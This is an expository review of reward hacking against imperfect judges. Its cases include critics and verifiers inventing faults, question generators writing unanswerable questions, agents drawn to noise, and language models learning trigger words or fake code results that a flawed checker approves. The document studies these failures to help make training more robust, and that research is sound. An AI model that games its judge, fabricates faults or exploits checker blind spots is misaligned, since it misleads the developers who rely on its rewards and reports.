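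An agent that only reports errors can't introduce an error into a label to get rewarded for fixing it, but it can report errors that don't exist. Whether this increases its reward depends on how well the judge can tell real errors from invented ones.

OpenAI's CriticGPT writes comments on faults in computer code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained it using a reward model fitted to contractors' overall ratings of critiques. The contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that a language model had written, then compared several critiques of the result. They were told to favour accurate and concise critiques and to mark down nitpicking, so the reward is not a simple count of alleged faults. They also knew of at least one real bug in the code, because they had put it there. Critics trained without the inserted bugs were much worse, probably because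 raters agreed less about which critiques were good.

Critics that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. A longer list of complaints is more likely to include any given bug, but also a false one. Trained critics produced fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than ChatGPT, but the rate stayed far above that of human reviewers, and McAleese and colleagues call it "still quite high". Reinforcement learning alone made the critic more cautious, so that it made fewer false claims but sometimes missed problems that ChatGPT reported.

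The payment per fault came back in a later step. CriticGPT generates 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and selects the one with the highest value of

reward model score + m × number of passages criticised.

Here m is the bonus for each alleged fault. Raising it makes critiques more complete but also adds more false claims. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which balance would be best for training other models.

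They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a human rater had called flawless. Where the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique in view, and in 24% of these cases found the problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second raters without critiques rated such answers that low only 6% of the time. The critic was finding real errors that people had missed. But about three-quarters of its reports didn't lead to a substantial downgrade, and some that did may have been persuasive false alarms, since the reviewers had read the critique before deciding.

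In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to read a mathematical proof, list its faults and give it a score s′ of 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the score experts had given the proof. Because the reward depended only on the scores, the verifier could earn the full reward on a proof that deserved 0 by scoring it 0, even if it had made up the faults it listed.

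To fix this, Shao and colleagues added a second checker, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the faults in the verifier's report exist and justify the score. They trained it on reports that experts had rated, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The right score with an invented justification now earns 1 × 0 = 0. On proofs held back from training, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate.

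The meta-verifier produced those quality figures, and its verdict was also part of the reward. The rise from 0.85 to 0.96 is therefore a rise in proxy reward, and we would expect it whether the verifier stopped inventing faults or learned to invent ones that the meta-verifier accepts. Better evidence comes from a proof-writing model that Shao and colleagues trained with the verifier as judge. Human experts gave its solutions to the 2024 Putnam competition 118 points out of 120. The model used a lot of computation to search for those solutions, but a verifier that mostly rewarded bad proofs could hardly have led to that result.

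The proof writer had the opposite fault. When it had to write and assess a proof together, it tended to declare the proof correct even where the separate verifier easily found mistakes. Shao and colleagues added a reward for honest self-assessment, weighted at 0.24 against 0.76 for the proof. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the model rates it worthless and nothing if the model rates it perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The model therefore earns more by admitting an error than by hiding it, but it would lose reward by making an error just to admit it. SCoRe's bonus would have lacked this property without the rule that credits each answer separately.

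### Crediting a wrong step because the model recovers

A wrong-then-right sequence can also earn credit because of how the reward model was trained. A process reward model scores each step of a worked solution, not just the final answer. Labelling steps by hand is expensive, so many designers estimate the labels. They take a solution up to some step, have a language model finish it several times, and check the final answers. In one common version, the step counts as correct if at least one attempt reaches the right answer.

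The label then depends on both the step and the model that finishes the solution. Suppose the step is wrong, but the model notices the mistake and recovers one time in five. With eight attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%, so the wrong step will usually be labeled correct. A correct step can also be labeled incorrect if the model fails later for unrelated reasons.

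*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared such labels with human ones. Between 61% and 67% of the labels matched, depending on which of seven models finished the solutions. A bigger model didn't guarantee better labels. Labels from a 32-billion-parameter general model had an F1 score of 0.55, while those from a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematical model had a score of 0.70.

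Xie and colleagues then had another language model read the successful attempts and discard those that explicitly corrected the step being labeled. For the model whose labels initially had the lowest F1 score, accuracy rose from 61% to as much as 71%, and F1 from 0.52 to 0.71. The size of the gain suggests that these recoveries had caused a large share of the errors.

A process reward model trained on these raw labels recognised 93% of the fully correct solutions to school-level word problems but located the error in only 33% of the faulty ones. Filtering the labels raised the second figure to 56%, and further rounds of relabelling by the reward model itself raised it to 66%. Xie and colleagues used their models to choose among finished answers and did not train a policy on them. A policy trained on the raw version would get its rewards from a model that misses most wrong steps and whose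 training labels most overrate the mistakes from which a model can recover.

### Rewarding prediction error

A designer who wants to find a labeller's weaknesses may leave corrections out of the reward and set it equal to the size of the labeller's error. Burda and colleagues used this kind of reward to train curiosity-driven agents to explore games without seeing the scores. The predictor whose errors supplied the reward also trained on what the agents observed, so familiar places became predictable and stopped producing reward, and the agents moved on to unfamiliar ones.

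The method relies on errors shrinking with practice, and some never do. Suppose an observation varies around an average μ with variance σ², and the predictor's guess is m. Its expected squared error is

(μ − m)² + σ².

Training moves m towards μ, which removes the first term but not the second, which comes from chance. An agent rewarded with the whole error can therefore collect σ² on every visit for as long as training lasts.

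The standard example is a television that shows random pictures. Burda and colleagues put one in a simulated maze with a reward at the far end and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. No predictor could anticipate the next picture. Agents learned to reach the goal drastically more slowly, although some reached it consistently after very long training.

Unpredictable labels can attract an agent just as the television does. Suppose an image is so blurred that it could belong to any of ten classes with equal probability. The labeller's best prediction is a 10% chance for each class. Its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the recorded label, is then ln 10, or about 2.3, whichever label was recorded. Its loss on a clear image that it has learned is close to zero, so an agent that is rewarded with the labeller's loss will collect blurred images. It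 will also collect images with wrong gold labels, at least until the labeller memorises them. Guo's count of mislabelled "hard" images pointed to this danger.

A reward for novelty can fail in much the same way without any predictor. In one account gathered by Dharna and colleagues, an agent playing Pokémon Red earned a reward whenever the screen differed enough from every screen it had stored. It left the first room quickly, then stayed in the starting town, where animated water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new screens. Raising the threshold for what counted as new solved the problem because the animations changed only a small part of the screen, but it wouldn't help with a television that fills the view.

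Two other remedies deal with randomness more directly. The first, *learning progress*, rewards the fall in the predictor's error instead of the error itself. This is E(t) − E(t+1) again, with E now standing for the error on one kind of observation. The predictor can't get better at predicting random pictures, so the television yields no reward on average. But progress is hard to measure because it is a small difference between two noisy estimates, and chance alone will sometimes make it look positive. If the reward ignores negative values, the agent can keep getting reward from these chance fluctuations indefinitely. It can also return to material that the predictor has forgotten and be rewarded for the same progress twice.

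The second remedy, *ensemble disagreement*, trains several predictors and rewards the agent according to how much their predictions differ. Suppose five predictors learn to forecast a coin toss. With enough data, they all predict a 50% chance of heads. Each still has a large error on every toss, but their predictions match, so the agent gets no reward for watching the coin. In unfamiliar situations their predictions differ, because the predictors started from different parameters and haven't yet had enough data to converge. This method has a serious drawback for an agent that is supposed to find a labeller's mistakes. If all the predictors have learned the same mistake, their predictions match, and the agent gets no reward for finding it.

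### Writing questions that a solver cannot settle

In several recent systems, written questions take the place of the television. One language model, the questioner, invents problems, and another, the solver, tries to answer them. The aim is to improve the solver without human-written data. Of these systems, later papers have examined R-Zero (2025) most closely.

Nobody supplies the right answers in R-Zero. The solver attempts each question several times, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label on which it trains. If p is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, the questioner's reward for uncertainty is

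1 − 2|p − ½|.

The reward peaks at 1 when half of the solver's attempts agree and falls to 0 when all of them do. The designers want questions at the edge of the solver's ability, but its answers can also split because a question is ambiguous, lacks a necessary fact or contradicts itself.

If a solver's attempts split evenly on a difficult but sound question and on a question with no right answer, each question earns the questioner 1 point. Once training has improved the solver so that nine in ten attempts agree on the sound question, that question earns only 0.2 points. The solver's attempts may stay split on the unanswerable question. As with the television, learning then uses up the legitimate source of reward and leaves the other one.

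Counts from R-Zero fit this account. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) sampled 200 questions from each of five rounds of training and had a stronger language model check whether they were valid.

The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero's filter keeps only questions with an agreement rate between 0.3 and 0.8. In the fifth round, 27.6% of the questions that passed it were valid, so the filter was discarding valid questions at a higher rate than invalid ones.

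The same paper tested whether the invalid questions did any harm. It trained a solver on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. Both contained the same 766 valid questions, but one had the remaining 507 in their original form and the other had them repaired. The paper concludes from the comparison that invalid questions contribute to the solver's decline.

*Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that pseudo-label accuracy also fell, from 79% to 63% in R-Zero and from 72% to 61% over three rounds in VisPlay, a similar system for questions about images. These declines alone don't prove that the questioner was exploiting its reward, because a solver also makes more mistakes on sound questions when they are harder. The validity counts are stronger evidence, although they rest on another model's judgement. Whatever the cause, after these declines more than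 a third of the solver's training labels were wrong, and majority voting can reinforce such errors.

Decline isn't inevitable, at least over a handful of rounds. *MM-Zero* (2026) describes a system that also trains on images and questions it generates. The average visual mathematics score of an eight-billion-parameter model rose from 50.7% to 54.1% in three rounds, and average accuracy was still improving in the fifth. These scores show that the training helped the solver on outside benchmarks, but they don't measure how many of the generated questions were sound.

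One way to avoid rewarding unanswerable questions is to require that somebody can answer them. PAIRED, a method from 2020, trains two players and a program that designs game levels for them. The designer's reward is the difference between the players' scores, so it gets nothing for a level that defeats both. The same rule applied to labels would reward an agent for items that the labeller gets wrong and a second labeller gets right.

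This reward has a loophole too. Dharna and colleagues report that PAIRED's developers tried it on a simulated robot, with the designer applying forces to the robot's joints as it moved. The designer applied noticeably stronger forces to the player that was supposed to struggle than to the one that was supposed to succeed. This widened the gap between their scores, and training failed. The developers never fully established how the designer told the two players apart, but they suspect it could do so because the players had begun to visit different situations.

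## Why does a labeller that is accurate on average fail under optimisation?

Even if a corrector earns nothing by breaking labels, its reward still comes from a model that makes mistakes. That model may be a separate judge or the labeller itself, and its designer usually knows its accuracy only as an average over a test set. This average is a poor guide to the model's accuracy during training, because selecting outputs for high scores favours those the model overrates, and because training moves the agent towards outputs that were rare in the test set.

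### Choosing high scores also chooses high errors

Suppose the judge's score P for an output is the output's true value T plus an independent error E, where T and E each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An output that scores u then has an expected true value of u/2, because T and E vary equally and so each accounts for half of the score on average.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the general formula for normal distributions. When both means are zero, it is

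E[T | P = u] = u · Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E)).

If the error variance were 1/4 instead of 1, the expected true value would be 80% of the score.

Suppose a designer wants the best of 1,000 outputs. If the designer could see the true values, the chosen output's value would average about 3.24, the expected maximum of 1,000 standard normal values. The judge's scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the top score averages about 4.58. Half of that, 2.29, is true value and the other half is error, even though the errors of all 1,000 outputs average zero. By a formula from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the correlation between score and true value is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and selection by score achieves exactly that fraction of the possible gain.

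This effect wastes part of the optimisation but doesn't make the outputs worse. A higher score always means a higher expected true value, since u/2 rises with u. But the true reward eventually fell in the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, so the paper concludes that the errors had a different distribution or that another kind of failure was involved. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve, can let some policies earn unlimited reward with no gain in true value.

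*Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that the selection effect seems the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayes' rule tells the designer how much to discount each score. If the discount is the same for every output, the same output still comes first. The discount can change the ranking when the judge is more reliable about some outputs than others. Suppose true values and the judge's errors are normally distributed with mean 0. True values have variance 1, while errors have variance 1/4 for familiar outputs and 4 for unfamiliar ones. A familiar output that scores 3 then has an expected true value of 2.4, while an unfamiliar one that scores 5 has an expected true value of only 1. An agent trained on the raw scores will prefer the unfamiliar output. To correct for this, the designer would have to know how wrong the judge is about outputs that nobody has checked.

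### Testing on one set of outputs and training on another

An accuracy figure depends on which kinds of output are tested and how often each kind occurs. Suppose a judge is wrong on 0.1% of typical outputs, and its only mistake is to approve every output of one bad kind. An agent can then get the full proxy reward and no true reward by producing only that kind. The judge is still 99.9% accurate on typical outputs, but its accuracy on this agent's outputs is zero.

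Whether training leads the agent to falsely approved outputs depends on how the judge scores them. If every approved output gets one point, right outputs score the same as falsely approved ones, and the agent may settle on whichever is easier to produce. If the judge gives graded scores, it can score a wrong output above the right ones. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty. This policy multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the score and β is the weight on the penalty, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

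Suppose half of the starting policy's outputs are right and score 1, while one in a thousand is wrong and scores 2. With β at 0.1, the extra point multiplies the ratio of overrated outputs to right ones by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The overrated outputs start out 500 times rarer than the right ones and end up about 44 times more common.

More data from the starting policy may not help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that fitting a reward model to that policy's outputs gives an inconsistent estimate for the updated policy, meaning that the fitted parameters need not approach the right ones for the new outputs as the number of old outputs grows.

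*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better. The model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving quality. According to the paper, failures of this type are probably the main reason that true reward fell in its experiments. *Embedded Agency* compares this failure to extrapolation and the selection effect to interpolation, and warns that the change from one to the other can be sharp and hard to anticipate.

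The items given to the agent can change, as well as its outputs. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) analyses the two shifts separately because they have different causes and remedies. For example, a label corrector might receive photographs from a new camera. Before training starts, the designer can test the judge on a sample of those photographs, but not on the corrector's future outputs, which don't exist yet.

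### How well accuracy predicts the outcome

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the performance of the policy trained on it. They trained ten reward models on preference data, randomly flipping a different share of the labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they trained one policy on the proxy and another on the "true" model, then calculated the first policy's improvement as a share of the second's.

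The correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 when the policy picked the highest-scoring of several answers, and 0.64 under reinforcement learning. Accuracy therefore accounted for about 57% of the variation in the first case and 41% in the second (the squared correlations). Judges with similar accuracy sometimes produced policies of quite different quality.

The choice of test answers also mattered. Accuracy predicted the results of reinforcement learning better when the test compared top-ranked answers with middling ones. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because reinforcement learning pushes the policy further towards high-ranked answers. Testing on answers from the model they were about to train did not consistently help, perhaps because training then changed the model.

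*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found some weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss withstand optimisation about equally well, whatever combination of model size and data produced that loss. But neither study deliberately gave its judges a systematic error, and an average is least informative about errors of that kind.

### What a low test error can guarantee

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) ask in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* whether any test error is low enough to guarantee a good policy. They measure a policy by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible policy, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). An *error-regret mismatch* occurs when a reward model has low error on the data but the policy trained with that model has high regret.

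Let R be the true reward, R̂ the learned reward and D the distribution on which the designer measures the error. The designer chooses a tolerated error ε and a tolerated regret L. Lukas Fluri's online summary of the paper gives the definition of a *safe* distribution. D is safe if every reward model that meets the first condition below also meets the second:

- The average of |R̂ − R| under D, divided by the range of R, is at most ε.
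- Every policy that is optimal for R̂ has regret below L under R.

If D gives every possible output some probability, a small enough ε always makes it safe. Proposition 3.2 of the paper shows how small is sufficient:

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of J / range of R) × min D × L.

Here γ is the discount factor, J is the total reward a policy earns, and min D is the probability of the rarest combination of situation and action. In a one-step problem γ has no effect, so the first factor is 1/√2, and normalising the ranges makes their ratio 1. If the rarest output has a probability of one in a million and the allowed regret is 0.1, the test error must be below 0.000001 × 0.1/√2, or about 7 in 100 million.

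Guaranteeing low regret can require a very small average error. Suppose the rarest output has a probability of one in a million and is worth 0.1 less than the best one. A reward model overrates this output by slightly more than 0.1 and is exact on all the others. Its average error is only about 1 in 10 million, but the policy that maximises its reward always produces the rare output, which gives a regret of 0.1. A test on 100,000 random outputs would miss that output about 90% of the time. The average error must be even smaller when the agent has more options, because the rarest of N outputs has a probability of at most 1/N.

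Proposition 3.3 instead starts from a fixed error limit ε. D is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least L and D assigns that policy's outputs a total probability below ε. A reward model can then give those outputs the highest scores, be exact everywhere else, and still have an average error within the limit. The judge that was wrong on 0.1% of outputs is an example.

If there are at least 1/ε such bad policies and no two of them ever do the same thing, every data distribution is unsafe, because the test data can't cover them all well enough. For an ε of 0.1%, a thousand policies are enough. Lukas Fluri's example is a chatbot that could give harmful answers in many styles, such as replacing every space with a cat emoji. A reward model could overrate one rare style with almost no effect on its test error. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist with a KL penalty.

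These are worst-case results, because a single bad reward model is enough to make a distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce that model. The summary acknowledges that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and that nobody has yet established how far these failures explain errors seen in practice. It calls the results "weak evidence" that current methods aren't mature enough for high-stakes use. But it argues that the conditions are realistic for language models, because these models give most of their probability to a tiny fraction of possible answers.

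The theorems therefore show that a low test error can't guarantee a good policy, but they don't show how often training goes wrong. A real network is unlikely to be exact everywhere except at one point, since learning about one output also changes its scores for similar ones. But training can also go wrong with a less extreme reward model, if the model overrates some outputs that the agent can learn to produce.

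### Corrupted reward channels

An agent that knew its rewards might be wrong could perhaps allow for the errors. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues tested this idea mathematically in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). In their model, each state has a true reward, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the agent observes. For a label corrector, a state could be one way of labelling the data, and the observed reward could be the judge's score for that labelling.

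If the corruption can take any form, no agent can do well in every world. Every world has a counterpart in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption produces the same observed rewards. An agent can't tell the two apart, so the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other.

Everitt and colleagues then made the problem much easier by letting the agent reach any state and stay there, and by allowing at most two corrupt states. Suppose there are 100 states with observed rewards of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The agent explores them all and settles in the state with an observed reward of 1. The observed rewards may all be accurate, but it's also possible that this state's true reward is 0.01 and that the state with an observed reward of 0.01 has a true reward of 1. The observations are identical in both cases, so the agent makes the same choice. In the second case it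 earns 0.01 per step when it could have earned 1, a regret of 0.99.

With n states, the regret in this construction is 1 − 1/n. The 98 accurate rewards don't help because the agent spends nearly all its time in one state. An agent that treats the observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones can fail just as badly, because the evidence is the same in both cases.

Everitt and colleagues also ran an experiment on a grid of 25 tiles. Four tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. A standard reinforcement learning agent ended with an average observed reward of 0.92 and an average true reward of 0.009. The corrupt tile's advantage of 0.1 in observed reward was enough to keep the agent there almost all the time.

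The agent can't discover the corruption because it learns a state's reward only by visiting that state, so it has nothing to check an inflated reward against. Everitt and colleagues prove that it can learn the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be free of corruption or from more than 2q states, where q is the largest possible number of corrupt states. If at most two states are corrupt, for example, at least three of any five observations from different states are correct, so the majority is right.

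A label corrector might get such information from gold labels or from a vote among several judges. The vote is weaker, because the proof assumes that errors depend on where the agent makes the observation and not on which state it is observing. Everitt and colleagues consider this assumption natural for faulty sensors, but say that mistakes by a human evaluator probably need different assumptions. Five judges trained on the same faulty labels could all overrate the same output.

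An agent without extra information can limit the damage by optimising less hard. A *quantilising* agent chooses at random among all states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. If 0.1% of states are corrupt and good states are plentiful, its regret is at most about 0.06. On the grid with four good tiles, quantilising agents earned an average true reward of 0.67 to 0.77, depending on the threshold. With only one good tile, they earned 0.05 to 0.38.

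### When a proxy cannot be hacked

For Skalse and colleagues' cleaning robot, a proxy that counted only the attic and the bedroom was safe despite its errors, as long as the robot followed one fixed plan. It is no longer guaranteed to be safe if the robot can choose between plans at random.

Suppose the robot always cleans the attic and the kitchen, which earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 2. Cleaning the whole house earns a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of 3. If the robot switches to cleaning the whole house on some days and nothing on the others, it matches its old proxy reward by cleaning on half of the days, but it has to clean on two-thirds of them to match its old true reward. If it cleans on 58% of days, its average proxy reward rises to about 1.17 and its average true reward falls to about 1.75.

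The same construction works in general because average reward is linear, so a policy that mixes two others earns the corresponding mix of their rewards. Mixing the best policy with the worst can produce any average reward in between. For any third policy, one such mix matches its true reward and one matches its proxy reward. If these two mixes differ, a mix halfway between them does better than the third policy on one reward and worse on the other. Such reversals are impossible only if the two mixes are the same for every policy, in which case both rewards rank all policies identically.

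This argument covers agents that pick a plan at random and stick to it. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for agents that choose at random at each step. The result still holds if the designer considers only policies that are close to optimal under the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones. But for a finite set of policies, some imperfect but unhackable proxy always exists.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because it counts reversals that training would almost never produce, such as when an agent learning to wash dishes happens to solve climate change.

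Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a definition closer to how designers choose proxies. They require only that the proxy correlates with the true reward over the states and actions of some *base policy*. In ordinary human driving, for example, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes, so speed is a reasonable proxy for traffic flow. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it, π\*, earns less true reward than the base policy π₀. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes this condition, in slightly different notation, as

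J(π\*) < J(π₀),

where J is the average true reward. A judge can meet the correlation requirement and still be badly wrong about anything the base policy rarely does. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the correlation broke down under training in four realistic settings, including training from human feedback, and that the true reward fell below the base policy's.

The two definitions can disagree about the running example. Suppose the corrector earns one point per approval and the designer undoes every rejected change. Changing all 1,000 labels then earns more points than fixing only the errors, but leaves 950 labels right instead of 995. This makes the reward hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition. Laidlaw and colleagues, however, count a result as hacking only if it is worse than the base policy's. If the base policy leaves the labels alone, 900 are right, so a result of 950 is not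 hacking by their definition. If the designer lets the rejected changes stand, only 100 labels are right, which is far below the base policy's 900.

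## Which errors does an agent learn to exploit?

In the running example, the penalty for rejected changes made wrong changes not worth making, but only because every wrong change had the same 5% chance of approval. Most judges are more likely to approve some wrong changes than others. If an agent can tell which wrong changes the judge will approve, it can make only those and avoid the penalty.

### Random and systematic errors

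*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) calls a judge's error random if its probability depends only on whether the output is right, and systematic if the probability also depends on something else about the input or output, such as the answer's format or a word in it.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, found a systematic error in one of four programs that check mathematical answers. Given answers that were off by one, three programs rejected them all and the fourth approved 16%. The fourth approved none when the right answer was below 10,000 and all of them when it was 10,000 or more, because it tolerates a relative error of 0.01%, or one part in 10,000.

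*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, calls a systematic false approval exploitable if the policy can trigger it often enough for training to reinforce it. No policy can exploit a random error, because every wrong output has the same chance of being approved.

### Why random errors only weaken the signal

Suppose a judge gives 1 point for an approval and nothing for a rejection. It approves a wrong output with probability a and rejects a right one with probability b, whatever else is true of the output. A right output then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. The difference between them is

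J = 1 − a − b.

Statisticians call J Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one that approves right and wrong outputs equally often, and negative for one that approves wrong outputs more often than right ones.

The usual algorithm compares each output's score with the average for its group. If a share p of the outputs is wrong, the average score is

(1 − p)(1 − b) + pa = 1 − b − pJ.

On average, a right output therefore scores pJ above the group average, and a wrong one scores (1 − p)J below it. With a perfect judge, these distances would be p and 1 − p. Random errors multiply both by J, so as long as J is positive, they shrink the signal without changing its direction.

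The standard version of the algorithm also divides by the spread of the scores in the group, which changes the speed of learning but not its direction. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Rate or Fate?* that the share of wrong outputs then shrinks towards zero over time if J is above 0, stays the same if J is 0, and grows until nearly every output is wrong if J is below 0. They trained a three-billion-parameter model to write Python programs while randomly corrupting its rewards, and accuracy on new problems rose or fell according to the sign of J, as predicted.

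The judge in the running example has a J of 1 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.9, so random errors would reduce its signal by a tenth. Much worse judges can still be useful. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, giving an average J of 0.2. Their model's score on a set of competition problems still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. When they reversed half the rewards, J was 0 and the model learned nothing.

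The theory is limited because it predicts where training eventually ends up, while real training stops after a fixed number of steps. It also assumes that the model sometimes produces a correct output, since otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. El Mansouri and colleagues, also covered by the survey, found that random errors lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model, when training had a fixed length and a KL penalty. In Lv and colleagues' tests, one model collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were wrong, although the theory predicts slow learning at worst for a J of 0.4. Random errors with the same J can also have different effects. When Rad and colleagues held J at 0.3, training with a judge that mostly made false approvals produced a score of 14.6, compared with 16.0 for a judge that mostly made false rejections. A perfect judge produced a score of 20.8.

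### The same error rate with a pattern

In this version of the running example, each rejection carries a one-point penalty, and the designer again undoes every rejected change. If the judge's errors are random, the corrector does best by fixing only the 100 wrong labels, which earns 90 points and leaves 995 labels right.

Now suppose the judge approves any wrong change to 45 of the 900 correctly labelled items and rejects every wrong change to the other 855. The 45 items might all be faded scans that the judge can't read. The judge still approves 5% of the possible wrong changes (45/900), and J is still 0.9.

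A corrector that recognises faded scans can now make only those 45 labels wrong. This raises its total from 90 to 135 points and lowers the number of correct labels from 995 to 950.

The corrector can do this only if the 45 items have something in common that it can detect. Otherwise, it would have to learn them one by one. It might do that if it saw the same items many times, but what it learned wouldn't help on new data.

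### What happens when researchers plant the errors

Egashira and colleagues started with a perfect judge and added errors to it, so they could track the true reward throughout training. They gave language models sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly. The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B. Both models answered about 20% of the sums correctly at first and reached about 90% when trained with the perfect judge. Each of the 500 training steps used 64 new questions, and the algorithm compared four answers per question.

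The table gives the percentage of right answers on 500 fresh questions after training with different judges.

| Judge used in training | Qwen, 1.7B | OLMo, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Perfect | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Approves 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Approves 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
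| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Approves answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Approves anything containing a stock opening word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Approves anything naming a certain programming language | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo ended 13.5 points lower when the judge rejected half of its right answers. Rejecting a common format had little effect on the final result because the models learned to use another. Even a judge that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning, because Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo learned to write answers that the language detector misclassified.

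Systematic false approvals did much more damage. When the judge approved near misses, accuracy rose and then plateaued. By about step 50, the judge was approving almost every wrong answer the models gave. All four answers to a question then usually received the same score, so the algorithm had no differences to learn from. Accuracy also plateaued when the judge rewarded the stock opening word. The models put the word in front of mostly correct working, and once every answer contained it, improving the working earned little extra reward.

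Rewarding the programming language's name made accuracy collapse. The models began to write code for the sum and follow it with an invented result, as though they had run the code, rather than just adding the name to their usual answers. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, one such output gave about −33.05. The reward had reinforced this whole way of answering, which was nearly always wrong.

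Youden's index can't account for this collapse. The judge never rejects a right answer, so b is 0 and J is 1 − a, which can't be negative. The theory of random errors would therefore predict slow learning or none, but accuracy fell far below its starting level. That theory treats all wrong outputs alike, but this judge fully rewards one kind of wrong output and gives the rest nothing. The trigger is probably also easier to learn than how to answer correctly, because it works on every question, while each right answer takes fresh arithmetic.

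A judge with a lower error rate can produce a less accurate model. Egashira and colleagues changed the judge that approved near misses so that it approved only those above the right answer, or only those below it. These judges approved fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models, especially OLMo, ended up less accurate than with the original judge. The one-sided error seems to have pushed the models towards guessing too high or too low.

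These results all come from one type of arithmetic problem, but the main patterns held in three repetitions, with other versions of the learning algorithm, and in a 32-billion-parameter model.

### Which triggers take over

To find out why some triggers cause a plateau and others a collapse, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's *conditional advantage* as the average true advantage of the outputs that contain it. An output's true advantage is its true reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

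Suppose 20% of a large group of answers are right. The standard deviation is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4, so a right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = 2 and a wrong one has −0.2/0.4 = −0.5. If answers containing some phrase are right 30% of the time, the phrase's conditional advantage is 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.25. If they are right 14% of the time, it is −0.15.

Egashira and colleagues picked 51 three-word phrases that occurred in between 5% and 15% of the untrained model's answers. They then trained a separate model for each, with a judge that approved anything containing the phrase. The result depended on both the conditional advantage and how common the phrase had been at the start. Gupta and Joshi describe the loss of accuracy as following the product of the two, but Egashira and colleagues treat them as separate factors, and a product doesn't fit the four runs they describe in detail:

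| Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Product | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 12.1% | 0.033 | 0.68 |
| 0.21 | 5.1% | 0.011 | 0.72 |
| −0.14 | 5.9% | −0.008 | 0.89 |
| −0.13 | 12.8% | −0.017 | 0.02 |

Phrases that went with right answers spread whether they were common or rare, and accuracy reached a plateau. Phrases that went with wrong answers took over completely if they were common enough and died out harmlessly if they were rarer, probably because they compete with correct arithmetic for reinforcement. If the four answers in each question's group are independent, a phrase with a frequency of 5.9% appears in about 22% of groups, and one with a frequency of 12.8% appears in about 42%. The rarer phrase may therefore disappear as the model gets better at arithmetic, before it has earned enough reward to spread.

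Whether an error can be exploited depends on the policy. Egashira and colleagues repeated the programming-language test with the same judge that had ruined the other models, but this time they used a model that had already been trained to follow instructions. It never wrote the trigger word, so the error never affected its rewards, and the model learned almost as well as with a perfect judge.

The trigger also has to be reliable. When the judge approved only 80% of the outputs that named the programming language, learning was very slow but didn't fully collapse. At 50%, the models ignored the trigger. A right answer still earned a point every time, so using the trigger became the worse choice once a model could get more than half of the sums right.

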